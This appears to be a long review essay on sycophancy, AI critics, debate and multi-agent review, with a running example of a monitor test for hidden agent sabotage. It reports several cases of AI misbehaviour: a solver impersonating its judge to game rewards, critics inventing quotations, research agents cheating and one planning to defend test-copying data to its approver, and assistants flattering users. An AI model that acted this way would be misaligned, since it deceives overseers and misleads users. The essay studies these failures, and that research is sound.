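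The verdicts on MATH are better evidence that a critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. About half of the original answers were right, and with an even mix, 85% accuracy requires a d′ of at least about 2.1, wherever the critic sets its threshold. The 68% accuracy of the critic trained on examples requires only about 0.9.

A correct verdict is not much help if the critic's comments are vague. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 critiques and tested it on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. The share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of right answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, or pointed to an error without saying how to fix it.

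Its 80.6% may also be less impressive than it sounds. The actor's original answers were right only 14.4% of the time, so a critic that called every answer wrong would be right about 86% of the time on an unselected sample of them.

RefCritic's remedy is to reward the critic in two ways. The critic earns 1 point for a correct verdict on an answer. If it correctly judges the answer wrong, the actor writes several revisions, and the critic also earns the share that are right, multiplied by a weight λ. The researchers first trained with λ at 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then continued with λ at 1.

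This reward slightly favours finding fault. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has probability p of being wrong, and revisions of wrong answers succeed half the time. Calling the answer wrong earns 1.5p on average, while calling it right earns 1 − p. The critic therefore does better by calling the answer wrong whenever p is above 0.4. If only the verdict counted, the threshold would be 0.5. A developer who used a similar reward for plan reviews would need to check how often the critic finds fault with sound plans.

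The next table shows the share of right answers after one round of criticism and revision. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is the stronger of the two models because it has learned to reason at length.

| Critic's training | Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad problems | R1-Distill-14B, AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-14B, Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |
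| Examples only | 15.0% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 78.7% |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 80.4% |
| Then both rewards | 21.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 80.3% |

Adding the reward for useful comments clearly helped the weaker model, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. It made little difference to the stronger model. Perhaps the stronger model could already fix an error once the critic had pointed it out, so better comments added little beyond a correct verdict.

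For code, a test suite can supply the answer. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a coder and a critic together. The coder writes eight programs for each task, and a computer runs the tests on all of them. The critic predicts which programs will pass and names the likely cause of each failure, and it learns from the test results. The coder learns from a combination of the tests and the critic's scores:

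A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is how well a program did in the tests relative to its group of eight, S is how highly the critic scored it relative to the group, and ρ measures how closely the critic's ranking matches the tests' ranking. If the two rankings match, the critic's scores add detail to a pass or fail. If they are unrelated, ρ is near zero and the critic's scores have little effect. If the critic tends to rank the programs backwards, ρ is negative and the formula reverses its scores.

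With Qwen3-8B as the base model, this produced an average success rate of 48.3% across six sets of programming problems, compared with 44.9% for the same kind of training without a critic and 41.2% for a system of untrained models in which one was told to act as reviewer. On a set of real software issues from GitHub, the three success rates were 18.3%, 14.6% and 11.0%. A trained critic therefore appears to add something that prompting a model to act as reviewer does not. However, these figures measure the quality of the final code, not how often the critic objected to sound code. The safeguard also depends on having tests, which are needed to calculate ρ and so to know when to ignore the critic.

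### When a critic makes a search worse

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, tested whether adding a critic can do harm, using language models that had no special training as critics. The task was to find the best of 96 ways to build a model that makes predictions from a table of data. In each of eight rounds, the critic commented on the results so far and suggested what to try next. The system always kept the best option it had found, so one bad suggestion could only waste a round.

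The researchers compared this search with choosing options at random. With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight data sets. They measured the results by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the search did worse, the gap was typically about 0.03, but in the worst case the critic's advice led to a score of 0.68, compared with 0.93 for random choice. In that case, the critic praised a strong first-round option in every later round while suggesting steadily worse alternatives.

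More capable critics generally did less harm, but not reliably. Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than random choice on five of six data sets, by at most 0.031. When the researchers gave the 8B critic 20 rounds and 250 options, nearly all the harm disappeared. Random choice was already close to the best possible result in all of these tests, so even an excellent critic could have improved on it only slightly.

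The kind of error mattered more than how often the critic made one. Replacing good suggestions with random ones lowered the final score by less than 0.005, even when every suggestion was replaced, because random suggestions still explore the options. Suggestions chosen to point to poor options did real damage, although on most data sets the results clearly suffered only when such suggestions appeared in at least 60% of rounds.

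Du and colleagues express this as a condition. Suppose that in a share q of rounds the critic gives good advice, worth as much as the best of m random choices. In a share β of rounds, it steers the search towards something that cannot improve on the best result so far. The critic can help only if

q(m − 1) > β

To beat random choice, the critic's good advice must gain more choices than its misdirected advice wastes. Suppose the critic gives good advice in 10% of rounds, making each worth three random choices, and misdirects the search in 30%, wasting those rounds. On average, each round then gains 0.2 choices and loses 0.3, so eight rounds with the critic are worth only 7.2 rounds of random choice.

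Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the critic helps. For example, if half of all the options already reach the top score, a random choice will often do as well as the best of three, so good advice helps less than the formula suggests. The researchers also did not measure q, m and β for real critics. The model wrote the critique and made the next choice in the same response, so the experiment can't show whether the critique itself was at fault.

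A steady bias towards minor problems could waste a researcher's time in a similar way. If a critic sends her back to her sample size and error bars in every round of review, she may never get to the question of hidden sabotage. Unlike the search, which measures every suggestion, she has no measurement that would show when a reviewer is wasting her time. Du and colleagues used the search's measurements to limit the damage, with a simple rule that switched to a random choice whenever the critic's last suggestion had failed to improve the result. On average across six data sets, this moved the search from 0.0054 below random choice to 0.0005 above it.

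### Training models to agree less

Another approach is to make a general assistant or reviewer less agreeable, most directly by training it on the work of stricter people. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 79,000 expert reviews of machine learning papers. On 400 test papers, the model was considerably more critical than GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and the distribution of its recommendations closely matched that of human ratings.

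This shows that supervised fine-tuning can remove the generous scores that many assistants give papers. But a matching distribution doesn't establish that the model rates individual papers accurately, because randomly shuffled human ratings would also match exactly and would be worthless.

Developers could also try to correct the reward model so that later training no longer favours agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this on five public reward models. They selected questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest, and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The wrong answer then scored higher than the right one in 24% to 63% of cases.

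To reduce this, the researchers looked for a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then removed it before the model calculated its score. The table gives some of the results. The figures for wrong suggestions cover questions the reward model got right by itself, while those for right suggestions cover questions it got wrong.

| Reward model and questions | Wrong suggestions accepted, before | Wrong suggestions accepted, after | Right suggestions accepted, before | Right suggestions accepted, after |
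|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, MMLU | 34.6% | 35.9% | 35.5% | 37.5% |

The method mostly made the reward models less willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, though they did not begin to disagree with everything. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. Agreement with right suggestions fell in 18, and in all 18 it fell further than agreement with wrong ones.

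The experiment altered finished reward models and never used them to train an assistant, so it also didn't penalise wrongful agreement during training. A penalty applied only when the user is wrong might work better, but a developer would need to know when the user is wrong. The repair that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived has the same requirement.

The same technique worked much better on another bias. All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models chose it over a wrong answer about 23 percentage points less often on average. Removing the pattern for uncertainty reduced this penalty to almost nothing. A reviewer often has only a suspicion that a plan has a flaw, and an assistant trained with an uncorrected reward model could learn either to overstate the suspicion or to leave it out.

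AI systems have also begun to search for ways to reduce sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe an Anthropic project in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including sycophancy. Five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small model, and shared their results. For sycophancy, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B, and the agents tried to improve its scores on tests of whether it adopts a user's wrong answer, slants its feedback towards the user's opinion, or sides with people who describe their own bad behaviour.

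Almost all (98%) of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the model's own non-sycophantic answers as training examples. In one recipe from the project, a frozen copy of the model answers a question without pressure from the user, and the model being trained learns to give a similar answer when the user applies pressure. This needs no stronger model or human raters.

The best method also beat the untrained model on a sycophancy test that the agents had never seen, but much of the problem remained. In two comparisons that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores.

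To check that a method did no other damage, the researchers tested the model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. These tests don't measure whether the model still accepts a user's valid correction or approves a sound plan. Fein's results suggest that these abilities are most at risk, and developers have reason to check them because over-criticism also occurs in released models.

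The agents' own conduct is a small example of why such work needs critics. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts across the ten problems. In one case, an agent recognised that its proposed training data copied the format of a sycophancy test, and planned how to defend the data to the model that had to approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as best for each problem came from cheating.

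### From code and mathematics to research plans

Most of these critics were trained in fields where a test or a known answer can settle whether an objection is right. Two results, both in mathematics, show that some of what they learned carries over to new material. The two-stage critic raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on two sets of problems unlike those in its training, from 80.3% to 89.7% on simple word problems and from 19.4% to 21.4% on questions about theorems. RefCritic learned only from verdicts on whole solutions, but it located the faulty step better than critics whose training data marked errors step by step.

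CriticGPT provides evidence that critique training transfers beyond code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

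The comparison is inexact because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. A persuasive but mistaken critique may also have convinced some contractors. In the other 76% of cases, they didn't find that the critique identified such a serious problem. Even so, a critic trained on code pointed people towards real errors in other kinds of work.

None of these studies reports separate results for research plans or threat models. OpenReviewer comes closest to reviewing plans, since it was trained on reviews of research papers, but its agreement with human ratings doesn't show whether it finds the flaws that matter. Saunders's experiment is also relevant because it used ordinary prose and deliberately hidden flaws. However, it used summaries, which, unlike plans, a reader can check against an original text.

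CriticGPT's method could probably be adapted to plans. An expert would take a sound version of the monitor test, remove the instruction that tells the agent to hide its sabotage, and describe the resulting flaw. Raters who had this description could reward the critiques that found the omission. Ebadian and colleagues have already built pairs of this kind to test models on experiment designs. The training would also need unaltered plans, with a penalty for inventing flaws in them, because otherwise it could produce a critic that objects to everything.

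McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the errors that models naturally make. A critic trained on flaws that experts planted may miss those that no expert has considered, which are the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain in automated safety research.

It would be harder to reward a critic for comments that improve a plan. For the monitor test, the researcher could partly check the critic's advice by following it, running the test again with hidden sabotage, and seeing whether the monitor now catches less of it. If so, the critic found a real weakness in the original test. But nobody can run such an experiment for a threat model about a system that doesn't exist yet, so training would have to rely on people's judgement of which objections are convincing, perhaps with help from a second model that argues the other side, as in debate training.

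## Debate and group-review experiments

Debate relies on an opponent to find flaws, whereas training a critic on planted flaws requires somebody who already knows where they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a less capable judge, usually a person, who decides which of them wins.

### How debate works

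Both models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to bring it up.

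The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 splits she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. In theory, if both sides play as well as possible, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

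*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory of debate unrealistically assumed the honest side could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. In the paper's revised protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many.

Debate training assigns the critic a side, which should remove the reward for agreeing. If the judge gives a plan's defender a score r between 0 and 1, the critic gets 1 − r, so a critic that calls the plan sound gives up most of its reward. A prompt to play devil's advocate tells a model to attack but, unlike debate training, doesn't reward it for doing so.

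The judge in a debate may itself be an agreeable assistant. If it leans towards approving plans, it may reward the critic little even for a correct objection, and both debaters will learn to say whatever convinces that judge. The debaters are also usually copies of one model. If hidden sabotage never comes up in that model's reasoning, neither copy will mention it, however much the critic would be rewarded for doing so.

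### Debate compared with a single adviser

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see quotations that a program had verified. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

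| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Choosing the most persuasive arguments made model judges less accurate with a single adviser, as critics of approval training would expect, but more accurate in debates, where the adviser faced an opponent.

Much of debate's advantage here may come from the hidden story, because the debaters supplied facts that the judge lacked, whereas a researcher who judges a debate about her own plan has already read the plan. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks, such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Across nine tasks, debate beat a single adviser who had to defend an assigned answer. But when nothing was hidden, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge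 answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, got worse.

In another version, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught far more of its wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. On the text-only tasks with no hidden information, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a one-point drop in judges' accuracy when it was right cancelled about a five-point gain when it was wrong. Overall accuracy therefore did not improve on these tasks, although a developer who mainly fears approving a wrong answer might still prefer debate.

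### Judges that check the critic

More recent experiments help explain why debate helps some judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or abstract puzzle and argues for it. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

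| Debaters and judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones, so the critic had made them better at telling the two apart. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain halved to 7.3 points. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Liu and Gao found the same complacency about a code-analysis tool's reassuring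 results. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest testing both the critic and the judge before relying on a debate.

The critic in this experiment was free to agree, so the gains show the value of a second opinion, not of an assigned opponent. The critic's mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers, especially on the puzzles. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when they saw only the opening statements. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser instead of a critic did not close the gap.

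### Rewarding the critic for winning

Only training can show how rewarding a critic for attacking changes its behaviour. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using the smaller Flash Lite as a judge without access to the correct answers. In one set of runs, the judge scored the model's solutions directly. In another, a copy of the model first criticised each solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

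Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training against the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

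Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Debate training can evidently override a habit of conceding. But many of the early concessions may have been correct, since nearly two-thirds of the solver's answers were right at the start. Later about three-quarters were right, so a critic that rarely conceded must have objected mostly to solutions with correct answers. Some objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Debate worked here because the judge could still tell good objections from bad ones and usually rejected the quibbles.

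When the researchers weakened the judge by giving it no room to reason, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it leaves little room to explain a subtle flaw.

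They also trained critics using the correct answers. One learned to classify solutions accurately, but another was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore find a flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it, and neither a harsher prompt nor a stronger incentive to attack would fix that.

Evidence on open-ended questions remains thin. Both of these 2026 experiments used problems with checkable answers and left research plans and similar work for later. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models defended opposing statements for three rounds and were not allowed to concede. People who judged the debates corrected their views, while weaker models did not. This fits Khan's finding that people judged debates better than models did, and it gives the researcher a reason to judge a debate about her plan herself.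 But choosing between two statements is easier than finding a flaw that neither debater mentions.

### Discussion without assigned sides

In many systems that developers call "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The system then combines the answers by vote or some other method. The models are not assigned opposing sides, and none is rewarded for proving another wrong.

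Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their measure of failure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions where the models disagreed and at least one began with the right answer. It is the share of those questions on which the group did not finally agree on that answer.

| Group | MMLU Pro accuracy, one model | MMLU Pro accuracy, group | MMLU Pro collapse | CommonsenseQA accuracy, one model | CommonsenseQA accuracy, group | CommonsenseQA collapse |
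|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Three Qwens | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| Two Llamas | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Three Llamas | 62.9% | 65.2% | 36.6% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 49.4% |

These figures overstate how often models abandoned right answers, because the measure also counts groups that were still disagreeing at the end. A pair that settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would have a collapse rate of 50%. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports a narrower figure. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of them (23.9%) they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer by the third round. This figure still includes any questions on which every model was wrong from the start.

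Yao and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers more often in settings where they more often echoed the others without reasoning of their own (correlation 0.90). To see whether personality could help, they gave each model one of eight roles, from a combative "troublemaker" to an agreeable "peacemaker". They recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, but the gains were small. On CommonsenseQA, the best combination for two Qwens scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without roles. For Qwen paired with Llama, the best combination was two troublemakers, which scored 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without roles. Qwen answering alone scored 85.5%.

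Making a judge more agreeable or more combative barely changed the results. That may be because the judge had to choose between the models' answers, so agreeing with one meant disagreeing with another. When a researcher asks for a verdict on a single plan, the researcher is the obvious person for an agreeable judge to agree with.

### Conformity, uncertainty and shared blind spots

Agreeing with the group can be reasonable when a model is uncertain. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that reliably solved the test tasks alone conformed to a wrong group 10.4% of the time, well below the 32% that the psychologist Solomon Asch measured in people in 1951. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, the same pattern Guo's team found when users suggested wrong answers.

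Ni (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a unanimous majority and found that they still represented the premise of their original answer (*Silent Dissent*). This resembles seeing a flaw and not saying so, but the models also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, so the finding doesn't show which premise they believed. Small changes in the set-up also had large effects. When Ni hid one small model's earlier answer from it, the share of questions on which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%.

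*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,913 transcripts in which models settled on an answer too early. In 1,053 of them, the models agreed because others had agreed. In 571, an early answer fixed the direction of the whole discussion.

Models can also agree on a mistake without influencing one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes false consensus caused by conformity from false consensus caused by using the same model for every agent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) offers some evidence that a shared model can have this effect. Even when agents began with different evidence and opinions, the group's majority view matched the underlying model's answer when asked directly in about 65–76% of cases.

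### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also miss a flaw because each member assumes checking for it is somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of nine Claude models, one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on this data, so the team had to choose between safety and cost. The manager gave each coder one part of the program, and the coders could not message each other. Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than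 programs it built alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Having coders review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system who could change any part of it. The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team, averaged over five models. The recommender was a second task, in which the program had to choose popular news articles while avoiding misinformation.

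| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, in points | Share of sepsis gain explained by testing, finding and fixing harm | Recommender safety score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | +24.1 | 84% | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | 74% | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | 76% | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | 6% | +5.3 |
| Lead and document | +31.8 | 62% | +8.5 |

The third column supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation for the results on the sepsis task. Ordinary teams were less likely than a single model to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to see that it missed patients. When they did see the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious.

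Agreeableness explains this result poorly. The same model did much better alone, and coders who could not talk to each other had little opportunity to defer to their colleagues. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap, so the safety lead's advantage probably did not come just from hearing that safety mattered. Here, nobody checked the whole because the coders stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often sensible behaviour.

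The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where testing, finding and fixing harm explained only 16% of the single model's advantage, and a safety lead alone hardly helped. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours, so the shares in the table don't prove that those behaviours caused the gains.

### One plan in a debate and in a discussion

Suppose the researcher puts her monitor test through a debate. One model defends the plan, another attacks it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The critic's reward is the probability that the judge rejects the plan. In the corrected copy, the agent has instructions to hide its sabotage, so the last objection in the table is false. The numbers are invented.

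| What the critic says | Reward on the flawed plan | Reward on the corrected copy |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The sample is too small | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The agent never hides its sabotage | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The critic never gains by agreeing, so it objects to every plan. Its best move on a flawed plan is to name the real flaw, but on the corrected copy it can do no better than complain about the sample size. The judge can therefore still tell the two apart, rejecting 80% of flawed plans and 30% of corrected ones (a d′ of about 1.4).

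If the critic never considers hidden sabotage, it objects to the sample size in both kinds of plan. The judge then rejects 30% of each kind, and d′ is zero. The result would be the same if the critic named the flaw but the judge accepted the defender's assurance that the sabotage was realistic enough and gave the objection no more weight than the one about sample size.

Suppose a researcher asks five models to discuss a research plan. The first calls it thoughtful and suggests error bars. The second agrees and asks for clearer logging. A third model that had considered hidden sabotage now sees two favourable reviews. It may take them as evidence that the problem is minor, and it gets no reward for raising it. If a developer trained the whole group on the researcher's approval, all five would share the reward for a verdict she liked.

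*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) explains the results of such discussions by how accurate each model is alone and how often models withhold dissent. As a rough illustration, if five reviewers each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 83%. If a reviewer who notices it stays silent half the time, the chance that anyone mentions it falls to 56%. Copies of one model would do worse because their chances of noticing the flaw aren't independent.

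She could avoid some of the silence by collecting all five reviews before any model sees another's, but she would also get more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of inventing a serious flaw in a sound plan, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Splitting the plan among the reviewers would reduce her reading, but if one checks the statistics, another the logging and a third the code, none of them is assigned to check whether the test would catch an agent that hides. She would need to have one reviewer consider that question for the whole plan.

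## Evidence from deployed assistants and their users

Once an assistant is deployed, its users' approval can affect how the developer trains the next version and whether it releases that version. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. OpenAI released the update because test users liked it, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

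### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

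OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was trained. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

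The amplification formula shows how this can happen even if the primary signal is as accurate as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for a flawed plan the primary signal scores criticism 0.3 higher than approval, while the thumbs signal scores approval 0.5 higher than criticism. The model initially approves 40% of such plans, and β is 0.1. Training on the primary signal alone lowers approval to about 3%. Averaging the two signals favours approval by 0.1, and training on that average raises approval to about 64%.

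OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations mostly looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results.

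The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts those ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but this written rule was not enough to prevent it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

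This account of the cause is OpenAI's own judgement. The company published no measurements and did not report training the same update without the thumbs signal. The behaviour it described was mostly personal, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Nobody has shown that the withdrawn model missed more flaws in code or research plans than the version it replaced.

### How often assistants endorse what people do

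Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The models did this more often than people, by about 49 percentage points, although the abstract's wording of 49% more often sounds like a relative increase.

The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the counts for 3,027 requests for personal advice. People endorsed the action in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged about 87%. The gap is about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed actions more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%.

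Most replies took no clear position, and these rates exclude them. The same counts also give the results for all replies.

| Who replied | Endorsed the action | Objected to it | Took no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% |
| The 11 models together | 24.9% | 3.2% | 71.8% |

The models endorsed actions twice as often as people did but objected only a sixth as often. The low rate of objection matters more for critique, and the headline endorsement figure doesn't show it. Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model endorsed actions about as often as people did but objected in only about 3% of replies.

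The table is less reliable than the headline rates because it depends on where the grader drew the line between clear and unclear positions. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate clear endorsements from clear objections, but on 49% when they also had to sort the vaguer replies. The human comparison is also rough, because it relies on top-voted Reddit commenters and newspaper advice columnists, who probably object more readily than a friend or colleague would.

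The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts like those in ELEPHANT, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average, about the rate expected from random guessing. As with a benchmark that contains only false statements, this test can't show whether the models were lenient or unable to tell good behaviour from bad.

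All 11 models are now old. The newest was GPT-5, and the researchers finished testing in August 2025.

### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified in one version and unjustified in the other.

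In the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the assistant again.

Each participant saw only one version of the assistant, so none of them chose between the two, although researchers and journalists often describe the result as a preference for sycophantic AI. The other version didn't represent honest advice either, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore shows that people give better ratings to an assistant that always sides with them than to one that always sides against them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version.

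People also seemed not to notice when an assistant was taking their side. When they wrote down their impressions, 7% of those with the affirming version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the disapproving one. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt. A favourable review in dry, technical prose could therefore mislead the researcher with the monitor test as much as a warm one.

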